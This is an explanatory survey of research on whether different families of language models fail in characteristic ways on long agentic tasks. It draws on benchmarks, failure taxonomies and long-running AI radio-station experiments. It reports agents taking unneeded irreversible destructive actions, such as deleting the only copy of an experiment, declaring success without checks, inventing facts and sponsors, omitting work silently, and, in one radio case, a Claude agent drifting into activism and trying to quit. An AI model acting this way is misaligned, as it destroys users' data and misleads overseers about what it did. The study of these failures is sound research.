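# Do different families of language models fail in different ways on long tasks?

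## What is a characteristic failure, and what would show that one exists?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains it on an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies release their models in families, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each family contains many versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.1, which differ in age and often in size. Every model has a context window, which is the text it can use at one time. Text outside the window doesn't affect what the model writes next.

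An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools towards a goal. It reads a file, sends an e-mail or runs a command, receives the result, and picks the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and prompts, and controls what drops out of the context window when it fills up. The model always works inside a harness, so a test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of the agent's thoughts, actions and results during that run.

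A task has a long horizon when it consists of many dependent steps, anything from dozens of actions to months of operation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR tracks how difficult a task AI agents can finish, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. Debugging a complex system has a long horizon because each fix exposes a new problem.

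People who use agents for long tasks tend to feel that the models have distinct "personalities", an impression that *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) tries to measure. A characteristic failure would be a bad trait of this kind, a way of going wrong that recurs across a family's runs and tasks and is less common in other families.

### Why length matters

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is about 37% (0.99^100), and its chance of completing a 200-step task is 13%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

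*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to solve for task length. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest task that a model can finish with probability s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, that is 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. Two models that look the same in a short chat can therefore look very different after a month of work, so long tasks are a good place to search for family differences.

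The formula wrongly assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Then they rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a clean history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Larger models also showed this effect, but recent "thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that mistakes cluster in real agent runs too.

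Failures also cluster by task. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5 performed on tasks near the limit of its ability, where it succeeds about half the time overall. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If each task had six runs (METR's usual number) and each run were an independent coin flip, the agent would fail every time on only about one task in 64.

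One early slip in a ledger can produce thirty wrong entries, which should count as closer to one failure than to thirty. Six identical failures on one task may likewise be better evidence about the task than about the model's tendencies.

### Four styles of failure

In an invented example, an agent keeps a small bakery's accounts for a month. It enters sales and bills every evening, checks the books against the bank statement every week, and writes a summary for the owner on the last day.

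Confabulation means stating invented facts, sources or completed actions as real, with or without intent. For example, an agent keeping accounts never receives the flour bill, but enters £412 for it under an invoice number that no supplier issued.

In narrative drift, an agent's language, persona or picture of its situation gradually moves away from the task and the facts. For example, an agent working for a bakery writes its nightly notes as lists of figures in the first week. By the third week, the notes describe the bakery as under siege from its debtors, and the agent spends its evenings writing increasingly stern letters to a café that owes £30.

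Refusal to update means keeping a belief, plan or action after evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the agent enters the rent twice on the 4th. On the 9th, the bank statement shows only one payment, but the agent attributes the difference to a bank error and leaves the double entry in place through the end of the month.

Selective omission means leaving out available information or required steps without saying so. For example, an agent has a folder of cash refunds in its files all month, but its final summary leaves them out and doesn't mention that they are missing.

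Any of these could leave the owner with a wrong profit figure, so the outcome alone does not identify the style of failure. Someone has to read the trajectory. To detect confabulation, they have to compare the agent's claims with the documents it saw. To detect drift, they have to read its notes in chronological order. They can recognize a refusal to update only if they know when the contrary evidence arrived, and an omission only if they have a list of what the summary should have contained.

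A broad label can cover failures with many different causes. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, sorted 961 agent failures into eight conventional categories, and 264 were classed as "incomplete". When those 264 were grouped by cause, they formed 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action but never taken it, while others had kept researching until the run ended and never written the file.

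### Failure rate and failure profile

How often a model fails is its failure rate. How its failures divide among types is its failure profile. Here are two invented models, each with 100 runs of the bakery task, and with one main style assigned to each failed run:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 22 | 5 |
| Narrative drift | 3 | 6 |
| Refusal to update | 9 | 9 |
| Selective omission | 6 | 20 |
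| All failed runs | 40 | 40 |

Both models would score 60% on a leaderboard, but the bakery's owner would want to check Model A's entries against real invoices and Model B's summary against a list of what it should include.

A type of failure can make up a larger share of a model's profile without becoming more common. If the next version of Model A stops confabulating and changes in no other way, it fails 18 times instead of 40, and refusal to update rises from 23% of its failures to 50%, even though it refuses to update exactly as often as before. Profiles should therefore be read alongside the raw counts. Better models also have less certain profiles because they produce fewer failures to classify. With ten failed runs, a share of 50% is uncertain by about 30 points in either direction.

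A common failure isn't necessarily characteristic of one model family. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before they failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Failing agents in general seem to ignore such evidence, so this would be characteristic of one family only if it were more frequent there than in others.

*OmicsBench* (2026), a set of long bioinformatics tasks, provides a real example of this kind of contrast. The most common failure for every combination of model and harness was submitting far too many or far too few results. But made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of Grok 4.3's failures and writing no answer for 13%, compared with at most 7% and 5% for any other combination. This is decent evidence that Grok 4.3 fails differently from the other models on these tasks, but it doesn't show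 whether other Grok versions fail the same way.

### Family trait, version trait or accident

Suppose Model A invents invoices for a whole month and Model B never does. The difference could be a trait that A's family keeps across versions, a trait of this version only, or an accident in one run that continued because it was saved in the agent's memory.

A failure characteristic of a model family should recur in fresh runs with an empty memory, on other tasks, and in earlier and later versions of the model. It should be less common in rival models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one way a habit can pass down a family. After launching GPT-5.1, the company first clearly noticed that its models often used metaphors about goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.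 That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers without the setting. Text generated by models then went back into training data, and GPT-5.5 had the habit although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. A harmful habit, such as claiming that unfinished work is finished, could presumably be passed on the same way. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, so a developer that finds the cause of a habit can also stop it from being passed on.

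If a trait belongs to one version, fresh runs of that version should show it and related versions should not. Some evidence suggests that traits can be specific to a version. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* found that behavioural profiles shift from one model generation to the next. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gave models psychological questionnaires, found that answers vary less between repeats with one model than between models, and that models from the same provider can differ.

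Family resemblance may also be real for some makers and not for others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared the written reasoning of 25 models as they made strategic choices. Anthropic's models clustered tightly, while OpenAI's scattered. Across all the models, the distance between models from different providers was 1.33 times the distance between models from the same provider. Without Anthropic, the ratio fell to 1.0, meaning the models did not cluster by provider. These results concern reasoning style, not failures, but they are a reason not to assume that every company's models resemble one another to the same degree.

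A failure that starts by accident can look as stable as a trait of the model. An agent that invents one invoice on the 2nd, records this as normal practice in its notes and rereads them every evening may go on inventing invoices all month. If the notes are the cause, the habit should disappear when the same version restarts with an empty memory, and it should continue when a different model takes over with the same notes.

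Arike and colleagues ran versions of that swap in their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift. They had GPT-4o mini continue histories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini strayed from its goal less than it had in its own histories, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed in places where it never had before. Large gaps between the two models remained, though, and most of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

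*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models in a stock-trading simulation. From a clean start, these models hardly drifted. When they took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash began to drift as well, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. The explanations can therefore combine, since a history can carry a failure from one model to another, and a model's susceptibility to this may itself be a trait.

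The prediction about other tasks is hard to meet. Huang and colleagues took proposed explanations of single failures and built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the rest. They tested 94 explanations on at least three such tasks each. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for 20 explanations, and in none of them for 48. These results suggest that a convincing explanation of one failed run is a poor guide to how the agent usually behaves.

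### What else can pass for a family difference

Unequal capability is probably the easiest confound to overlook. A weak model may invent a figure because it cannot work out the real one, which a stronger model in the same family could. Sinha and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models kept a running total correct for many more turns than smaller models in the same families. Yet comparisons between families often mix sizes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) counts failure patterns for eight models on 100 research tasks, and the eight include Claude Opus 4.8, a large model, as well as the smaller GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Any difference in failure counts between Claude and the other two could be due to the model family or just to model size.

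The harness can also affect results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a hard coding benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. They want researchers either to keep the harness fixed or to test every model in every harness.

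Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give less weight to such gaps because most come from single runs. They tested seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest coding tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning with the same harness. The exceptions were specific pairings of harness and model. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, and this deficit coincided with replies being cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. A reader of those trajectories could easily mistake a cut-off reply for the model's own tendency to leave things out. The reruns make this the more careful test, but coding tasks are short compared with months of operation, where the harness's handling of memory has more time to matter.

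Comparing model families on different tasks is close to worthless, because long-horizon behaviour depends on the domain, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) stresses. Comparing a Claude agent's record in software with a Gemini agent's record in a simulated shop would show very little about how Claude and Gemini differ.

The most vivid experiments ran each model only once, which is a weakness because results can vary between runs. In The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, for example, each model had a single station. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that even on an ordinary coding benchmark, a score moves by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. Longer tasks leave more room for chance. On the office workflows of *SaaS-Bench* (2026), small early differences between runs of the same model led to very different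 endings, and an Opus and a Qwen model with the same best score on one task differed widely in how reliably they reached it.

Finally, another language model usually assigns the failure labels. Rahman and colleagues had two AI judges classify the same mistakes and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for ten broad groups of failure and 0.30 for the finest types, so the labels are better evidence for broad styles of failure than for detailed ones.

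Judges can also agree and still be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that penalized agents for inventing facts when they had only reported a teammate's errors. In some recorded failures, the agent did not write the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 45% of the hand-crafted failures in Who&When, a collection for studying which agent caused a failure, ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then produced a final answer itself, which a judge looking for confabulation could easily blame on the model.

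## How much of a long-task failure comes from the model, and how much from the task?

Agents from every maker fail on long tasks, and many of their failures look alike, so identifying a trait of one model family requires comparing its failures with this common pattern. Rahman and colleagues described the pattern from 2,518 runs: 1,851 of terminal work, 565 of software repair and 102 of bioinformatics. Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models did the terminal and software work, and Claude, Gemini and GPT models did the bioinformatics. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps and the bioinformatics runs 10, while the longest run had 200.

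Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any route to a solution. They agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on where the first one was (0.73). The researchers released 1,423 of the labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

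### What follows the first mistake

After a first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Around 84% of the failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so reading the end of a failed run rarely reveals the problem.

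These figures exclude the about 43% of failed runs that had no identifiable first mistake and went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. Narrative drift probably belongs in this group, in which case a search for the first mistake would tend to miss it.

An AI judge sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into ten groups. Bad actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Planning and reasoning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. The judge traced most bad actions to something earlier in the run. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed can issue a dozen commands that are rejected. A failure profile that counts every mistake equally can therefore make a reasoning problem look like a problem with commands.

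Some runs did damage and still passed. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark scored its run as solved. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action. Those runs are a small share, but a profile built only from failed runs would leave them out.

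### Does one mistake cause the next?

In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that one error leads to others.

Differences in difficulty could produce much the same numbers, though. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and the other 10 are hard, with a 50% chance. Suppose also that no mistake causes any other. Across all 100 runs, a step would be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the real software figures.

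Planted errors are better evidence because they change the history without changing the task. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in their running-total experiment, and they call the effect self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so mistakes in that text make another mistake more likely. The "thinking" models they tested did not show this effect, so susceptibility depends on the kind of model.

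Errors can also spread by changing what the agent has to work with, and reasoning doesn't remove this problem. An agent that deletes a file at step 12 has to do without it at step 40, however carefully it thinks. The AI judge's labels suggest that inherited errors make up a larger share of mistakes later in a run. The judge traced 42% of mistakes in the first third of a run to an earlier mistake, and 61% in the last third. Two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were inherited (kappa 0.64), so the increase is more reliable than the exact figures.

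### The same mistake costs more in some kinds of work

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved 72% of the tasks. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test exposes an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks often provide neither kind of feedback. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding or removing feedback, and they call the contrast between domains directional because the samples are small.

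Agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't, both in software (76% against 76%) and in terminal work (18% against 16%). Pooling the two domains makes noticing look harmful, because most of the noticing happened in terminal work, where recovery is rare. Any model family would look bad at recovering for the same reason if most of its runs came from terminal work.

The pattern appeared under all four harnesses that the researchers examined, and they conclude that it belongs to long tasks in general, whatever the model or harness. Their data can show that the pattern is widespread but not how much it varies between models, because the paper breaks its results down by domain rather than by the model that acted, and the harnesses ran different mixes of tasks.

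### Can another model find the mistake?

People can't read thousands of long runs, so most studies of failure rely on AI judges. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the step where each failed run first went wrong. The best score was 26.8% on software runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% on terminal runs (GPT-5.5). On the much shorter bioinformatics runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63%. The judges often came close. When answers within three steps of the correct one were counted as right, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7%.

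Judging whether a run failed at all was easier, but the judges erred in opposite directions on software runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, and 39% of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs. On terminal runs, however, Opus 4.6 flagged 92% of the failures. Its leniency on software came from the combination of model and task, though the software results alone could have made it look like a trait of Claude.

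The researchers also trained a small judge, Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. The choice of reward mattered a lot. Most steps in a run are correct, so a judge can be right most of the time by approving every step. Its accuracy would be 100% on correct steps and 0% on wrong ones. Averaging the two would give it a reward of 0.5, so the researchers multiplied them, which gives 0. They also added a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run. Scout located first mistakes better than the six large models. When it chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. Success also rose from 50.1% to 53.2% in bioinformatics, which was not in its training data.

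### Failure profiles of particular models

Comparing models fairly requires testing them on the same tasks at the same lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* does this with a benchmark called HORIZON, which defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. If an agent spends 50 actions on a shopping errand that needs only eight and still fails, it has failed at a short task. The researchers lengthened tasks gradually, either by inserting actions no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. They then ran GPT-5 variants and Claude models more than 3,100 times in total, on tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics.

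HORIZON's main comparison was between GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success tended to hold up for the first few extensions of a task and then collapse. Web tasks collapsed very early, operating-system and database tasks later, and robot tasks fell steeply from the start. After the collapse, the gap between the two models' success rates narrowed in every domain except robotics, partly because two models that almost always fail can't differ much in how often they fail. They could still differ in how they fail, but the paper's main breakdown of failure types pools the models and separates only the domains. In that breakdown, 72.5% of failures arose from carrying out the task, including poor plans and misread instructions, and 27.5% from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. HORIZON's design can separate the effect of length from that of the model, but the comparison is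 weaker evidence about families, because it uses only one model from each and GPT-5-mini is the smaller of the two.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives separate failure profiles for three models that diagnosed faults in simulated company computer systems, all inside the same harness. The researchers labelled the runs with MAST, a list of 14 failure patterns, and a run could show more than one.

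| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average score (recall) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure patterns per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs where actions didn't match the stated reasoning | 31% | 92% (of failed runs) | 94% |
| Runs where the agent lost earlier conversation | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The profiles are very different, but every row follows the order of ability, so the table may show the differences between a strong, a weak and a very weak agent more than those between Google, Moonshot (Kimi's maker) and OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B also doesn't represent OpenAI's leading models well, because they are far more capable.

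Some details are harder to explain by ability. Kimi K2 had particular trouble stopping at the right point, and often quit just before a solution or went on indefinitely. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it abandoned the original fault and began debugging its own scripts, typically after a minor tool error. Gemini 3 Flash tended to declare success without adequate checks, and did so 52% more often in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call poor checking the strongest predictor of failure, but they also list it among the failures that agents can recover from, so its importance is unclear. Their design holds the harness and the type of task constant, so it can't show whether Kimi K2 would have the same trouble in another harness. It also can't show whether other Kimi versions share the problem.

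Similar patterns can recur in every family. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by hand: 30 for each of three models in each of ten scenarios involving files, spreadsheets and databases. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Four patterns cut across all three:

- acting before checking, such as guessing the column names in a database
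- replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute
- reasoning from irrelevant data that happened to be in view
- breaking down under load, with malformed commands or endless loops

A pattern that occurs in three families could still be five times as common in one of them, so this result doesn't rule out that families fail in different ways. The runs were also short, with a limit of 20 rounds. The most useful comparison may be within one family. DeepSeek V3.1 outscored DeepSeek V3 even though the two share an architecture, and Roig attributes the improvement to additional training.

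### What changes when only the harness changes

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, researchers have to run each of several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) came very close, testing 12 models in five harnesses with only one combination missing. It used 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or reconciling charges, each with a cluttered folder of files, some of them out of date. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 53,100 runs. An agent passed only if it met every requirement of the task. The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the harnesses.

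The researchers averaged each model's scores in each harness and measured how much of the variation among these averages came from the model, the harness, and particular pairings of the two. The model accounted for 95.7%, the harness for 0.4%, and pairings for 4.0%. The model's share is so large partly because the scores ranged widely, from 18.8% to 62.5%. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%, which leaves about 18% for pairings.

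The pairings of models and harnesses give some evidence that models from the same family behave alike. All three OpenAI models did worst in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% there and at least 62.4% in the others, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% against at least 62.6%. The gap was small for GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model. All three also made 2.4 to 2.8 times their usual number of tool calls in Claude Code. Meta's models did not resemble each other in this way, since Muse Wonder Full did worst in Claude Code and Muse Wonder 1.0 did best there.

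The harness also changed the type of failure. Muse Wonder Full left no output files in 18.9% of its runs in Claude Code, and in at most 0.4% in any other harness. Someone who tested it only in Claude Code could have concluded that this model omits its work. In the restaurant task, agents had to name the files behind their choice. They picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name those files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in one of nine in OpenClaw. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that omission played a part in 51% of ShellBench failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. That article counts 13 models, so its figures may come from a slightly different set of runs.

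Because ShellBench averages over harnesses, it allows a better comparison of profiles than most studies. Its four best models have similar pass rates, so ability is less of a confound:

| | Pass rate | Pass rate if agents need not name sources | Runs that broke a safety requirement | Same, among runs that left files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 68.0% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
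| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 61.8% | 20.6% | 15.8% |

Safety requirements here are rules such as not recommending a duplicate payment. Gemini 4 Carbon broke them more often than the other three models did, but lost fewer points for unnamed sources. A safety gap of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 11.9) between it and GPT-6 Astra remains after removing the runs that left no files.

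This is decent evidence of a different profile, but it has weaknesses. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and human reviewers upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. Some safety requirements also count silence as a failure, so they partly measure omission. No other Gemini model took part, so the profile may be specific to this version.

Studies of coding have found much larger harness effects. ClawBeat's *10 Agent Harnesses That Change What the Same Model Can Do* (2026), a secondhand summary, describes an experiment in which GLM-5.2 solved between 23.2% and 52.4% of tasks, depending on the harness. In another experiment, GLM 5.1 went from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full coding adapter replaced a minimal one. ShellBench compared five finished products, and a crude harness presumably limits a model much more than any of them does.

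ShellBench tasks are also brief. The median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, far less time than an agent that works for months and may change version during that period. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 21 more demanding tasks, in which agents had to draw a specific biological conclusion from raw data on individual cells. It tested 17 pairings of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Only 125 of 1,068 completed runs passed.

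Five of the models ran in two harnesses, with 63 runs in each:

| | Passes in the maker's own harness | Passes in Pi, a shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 6 |

Diks and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than these totals suggest, because for each model the number of passes changed on three to six of the 21 tasks. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved different tasks in the two harnesses. But results would also change if a model repeated the tasks in the same harness, and the researchers did not measure how much. When Liu and Han reran coding tasks, as many outcomes changed as when the harness was switched. Also, Claude models never ran in OpenAI's harness, or GPT models in Anthropic's, so only the runs in Pi allow a direct comparison between families. There, Gemini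 3.5 Flash passed 14 times, Claude Opus 4.8 13 times and GPT-5.5 10 times, differences that chance could easily explain.

### How much depends on the task

The 95.7% that ShellBench attributes to the model comes from comparing scores that Koc and colleagues first averaged over the same 100 tasks. Averaging removes the differences between tasks, so the figure does not mean that the model explains nearly every failure. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have failed all three attempts on about 5% of tasks, but it did so on 25%.

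The published averages also allow a rough split for single runs. Let p be the chance that a given model passes a given task in a given harness and effort setting. Across the whole benchmark, the average of p is 44.4%. Agents passed all three attempts 28.2% of the time, which gives the average of p³, and failed all three 38.8% of the time, which gives the average of (1−p)³. Together these put the average of p² at about 0.334. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.444 × 0.556 = 0.247, and it has three parts:

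- Luck between identical attempts contributes the average of p − p², which is 0.110, or about 45%.
- Differences between the 12 models' average scores contribute about 0.021, or 8%.
- The remaining 47% comes almost entirely from the tasks. Some are harder for every model, and some suit particular models or harnesses better than others. The averages can't separate these two effects.

On everyday tasks, the choice among these 12 models explains much less about a single failure than the task does, and luck explains about as much as the task. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge graded each run only once, so some of this luck may come from inconsistent grading. This breakdown also covers only whether a run fails, not how, so two models could still fail the same tasks in different ways.

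On the 21 biology tasks, pass rates varied more by task than by model. They ranged from zero (on five tasks) to 51% across tasks, and from 1.6% to 25.4% across pairings of model and harness. Diks and colleagues also describe errors that recurred across Claude, GPT, Gemini, GLM, Grok and Kimi models. The agents often completed sensible intermediate steps and then drew the wrong conclusion.

In one task, agents compared tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells found alone. The data could show that certain genes were more active in the attached cells, but not whether that activity came before the contact or resulted from it. Models often claimed a cause anyway, and no pairing passed. To test whether agents would follow data that contradicted their expectations, the researchers in another task swapped the labels on two groups of cells and left the measurements unchanged. Many models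 reported the biology they would normally expect, or followed the data partway and then overgeneralized. This resembles refusal to update, and on these tasks it appeared in models from more than one maker.

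## What happens when different models are left running for weeks or months?

Most ShellBench runs took a few minutes, but narrative drift may take weeks to appear. Three projects have run agents built on several makers' models for much longer: four radio stations, a shared online workplace called the AI Village, and a set of simulated towns called Emergence World. These projects lack most of the control that makes ShellBench useful. Often only one agent runs on a given maker's models, and the organisers may replace its model partway through.

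Long runs also make drift possible because the agent keeps reading its own past work. After a month, much of what it reads is its own writing, either in full or as notes, so a phrase or an assumption that slips in once can reappear later. The errors that Sinha and colleagues planted worked in a similar way, but an odd phrase is harder to catch than a wrong total because it doesn't make a test fail.

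### Four radio stations

In December 2025, Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, launched four internet radio stations, one each for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to its report, *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), each agent started with $20 and the same prompt, which told it to develop a radio personality, turn a profit and assume that it would broadcast forever. The agents bought songs, planned shows, wrote what to say between songs, answered listeners, searched the web for news and kept their own accounts. The stations ran day and night, so the agents had to keep finding things to say whether or not anyone was listening.

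The company changed the models along the way:

| Station | Version in charge | What it broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro, 10–17 December | Warm introductions, then disasters paired with pop songs |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December–28 April | Business jargon, a catchphrase, one fixed template |
| Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5, until April | A spiritual phase, political activism, attempts to quit |
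| Claude | Claude Opus 4.7, from April | Apparently more stable |
| Grok | Earlier Grok, until May | Leaked reasoning, the same weather report for weeks |
| Grok | Grok 4.3, from May | Mostly nothing |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 by May | Steady, curator-like commentary |

Gemini's station is the best-documented case of narrative drift. For its first few days, Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best of the four DJs. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden. After 96 hours, it was talking about historical disasters and choosing songs as grim jokes about them. It followed an account of a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people with Pitbull and Ke$ha's "Timber", and its written reasoning shows that it chose the pairing deliberately.

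Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, took over the station on 17 December and began using phrases such as "structural recalibration". "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. The station used it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes. By February, all the commentary followed one template, with the same sign-off and eight show names that rotated by time of day. The Decoder reports that this pattern appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days.

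Gemini 3 Flash can't have copied the catchphrase from Gemini 3 Pro, because the phrase first appeared 20 days after the change. But it took over a running station, presumably with the music library and schedule that Gemini 3 Pro had built. When the habit ended would be more informative. If its 84 days ended on 28 April, Gemini 3 Flash's last day, they began on 3 February, which would fit a template that lasted until the version changed. But Andon Labs also gives 84 days for a different habit at Grok's station, so the figure may only be the length of the record that the company analysed.

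Gemini 3 Pro also became repetitive, within four days, but its content was quite different, so any family trait would have to be broader than the jargon. Perhaps Gemini models tend to fix on a theme and elaborate it. Two versions on one station are weak evidence for that, but the AI Village provides a little more.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, drifted towards political activism. It named the victim of a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also talked about unions, strikes and working conditions, including its own, and eventually tried to quit. On 4 March, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to immigration justice organisations.

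Andon Labs thinks the choice of cause was "probably arbitrary", and that other news would have set off the same behaviour around another subject. That would make the radicalization a trait of Claude. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a second Claude station with different news. Andon Labs also contributed to the outcome by sending automated messages of encouragement to keep the station going. Claude responded as if they came from an authority and became more defiant.

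Opus 4.7 has apparently been calmer, which suggests that activism isn't a trait of every Claude model. But it's a larger model, and Andon Labs has also moved the stations to a different harness, so the change of version may not fully explain the difference. Haiku's spiritual phase seems more likely to be a shared trait, because The Decoder notes that Anthropic's models had shown something like it before.

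Grok had trouble producing text suitable for radio. It mixed its reasoning with its script, so mathematical markup ended up in the broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". For 84 days, it reported 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes, or roughly 40,000 times. It also announced deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist.

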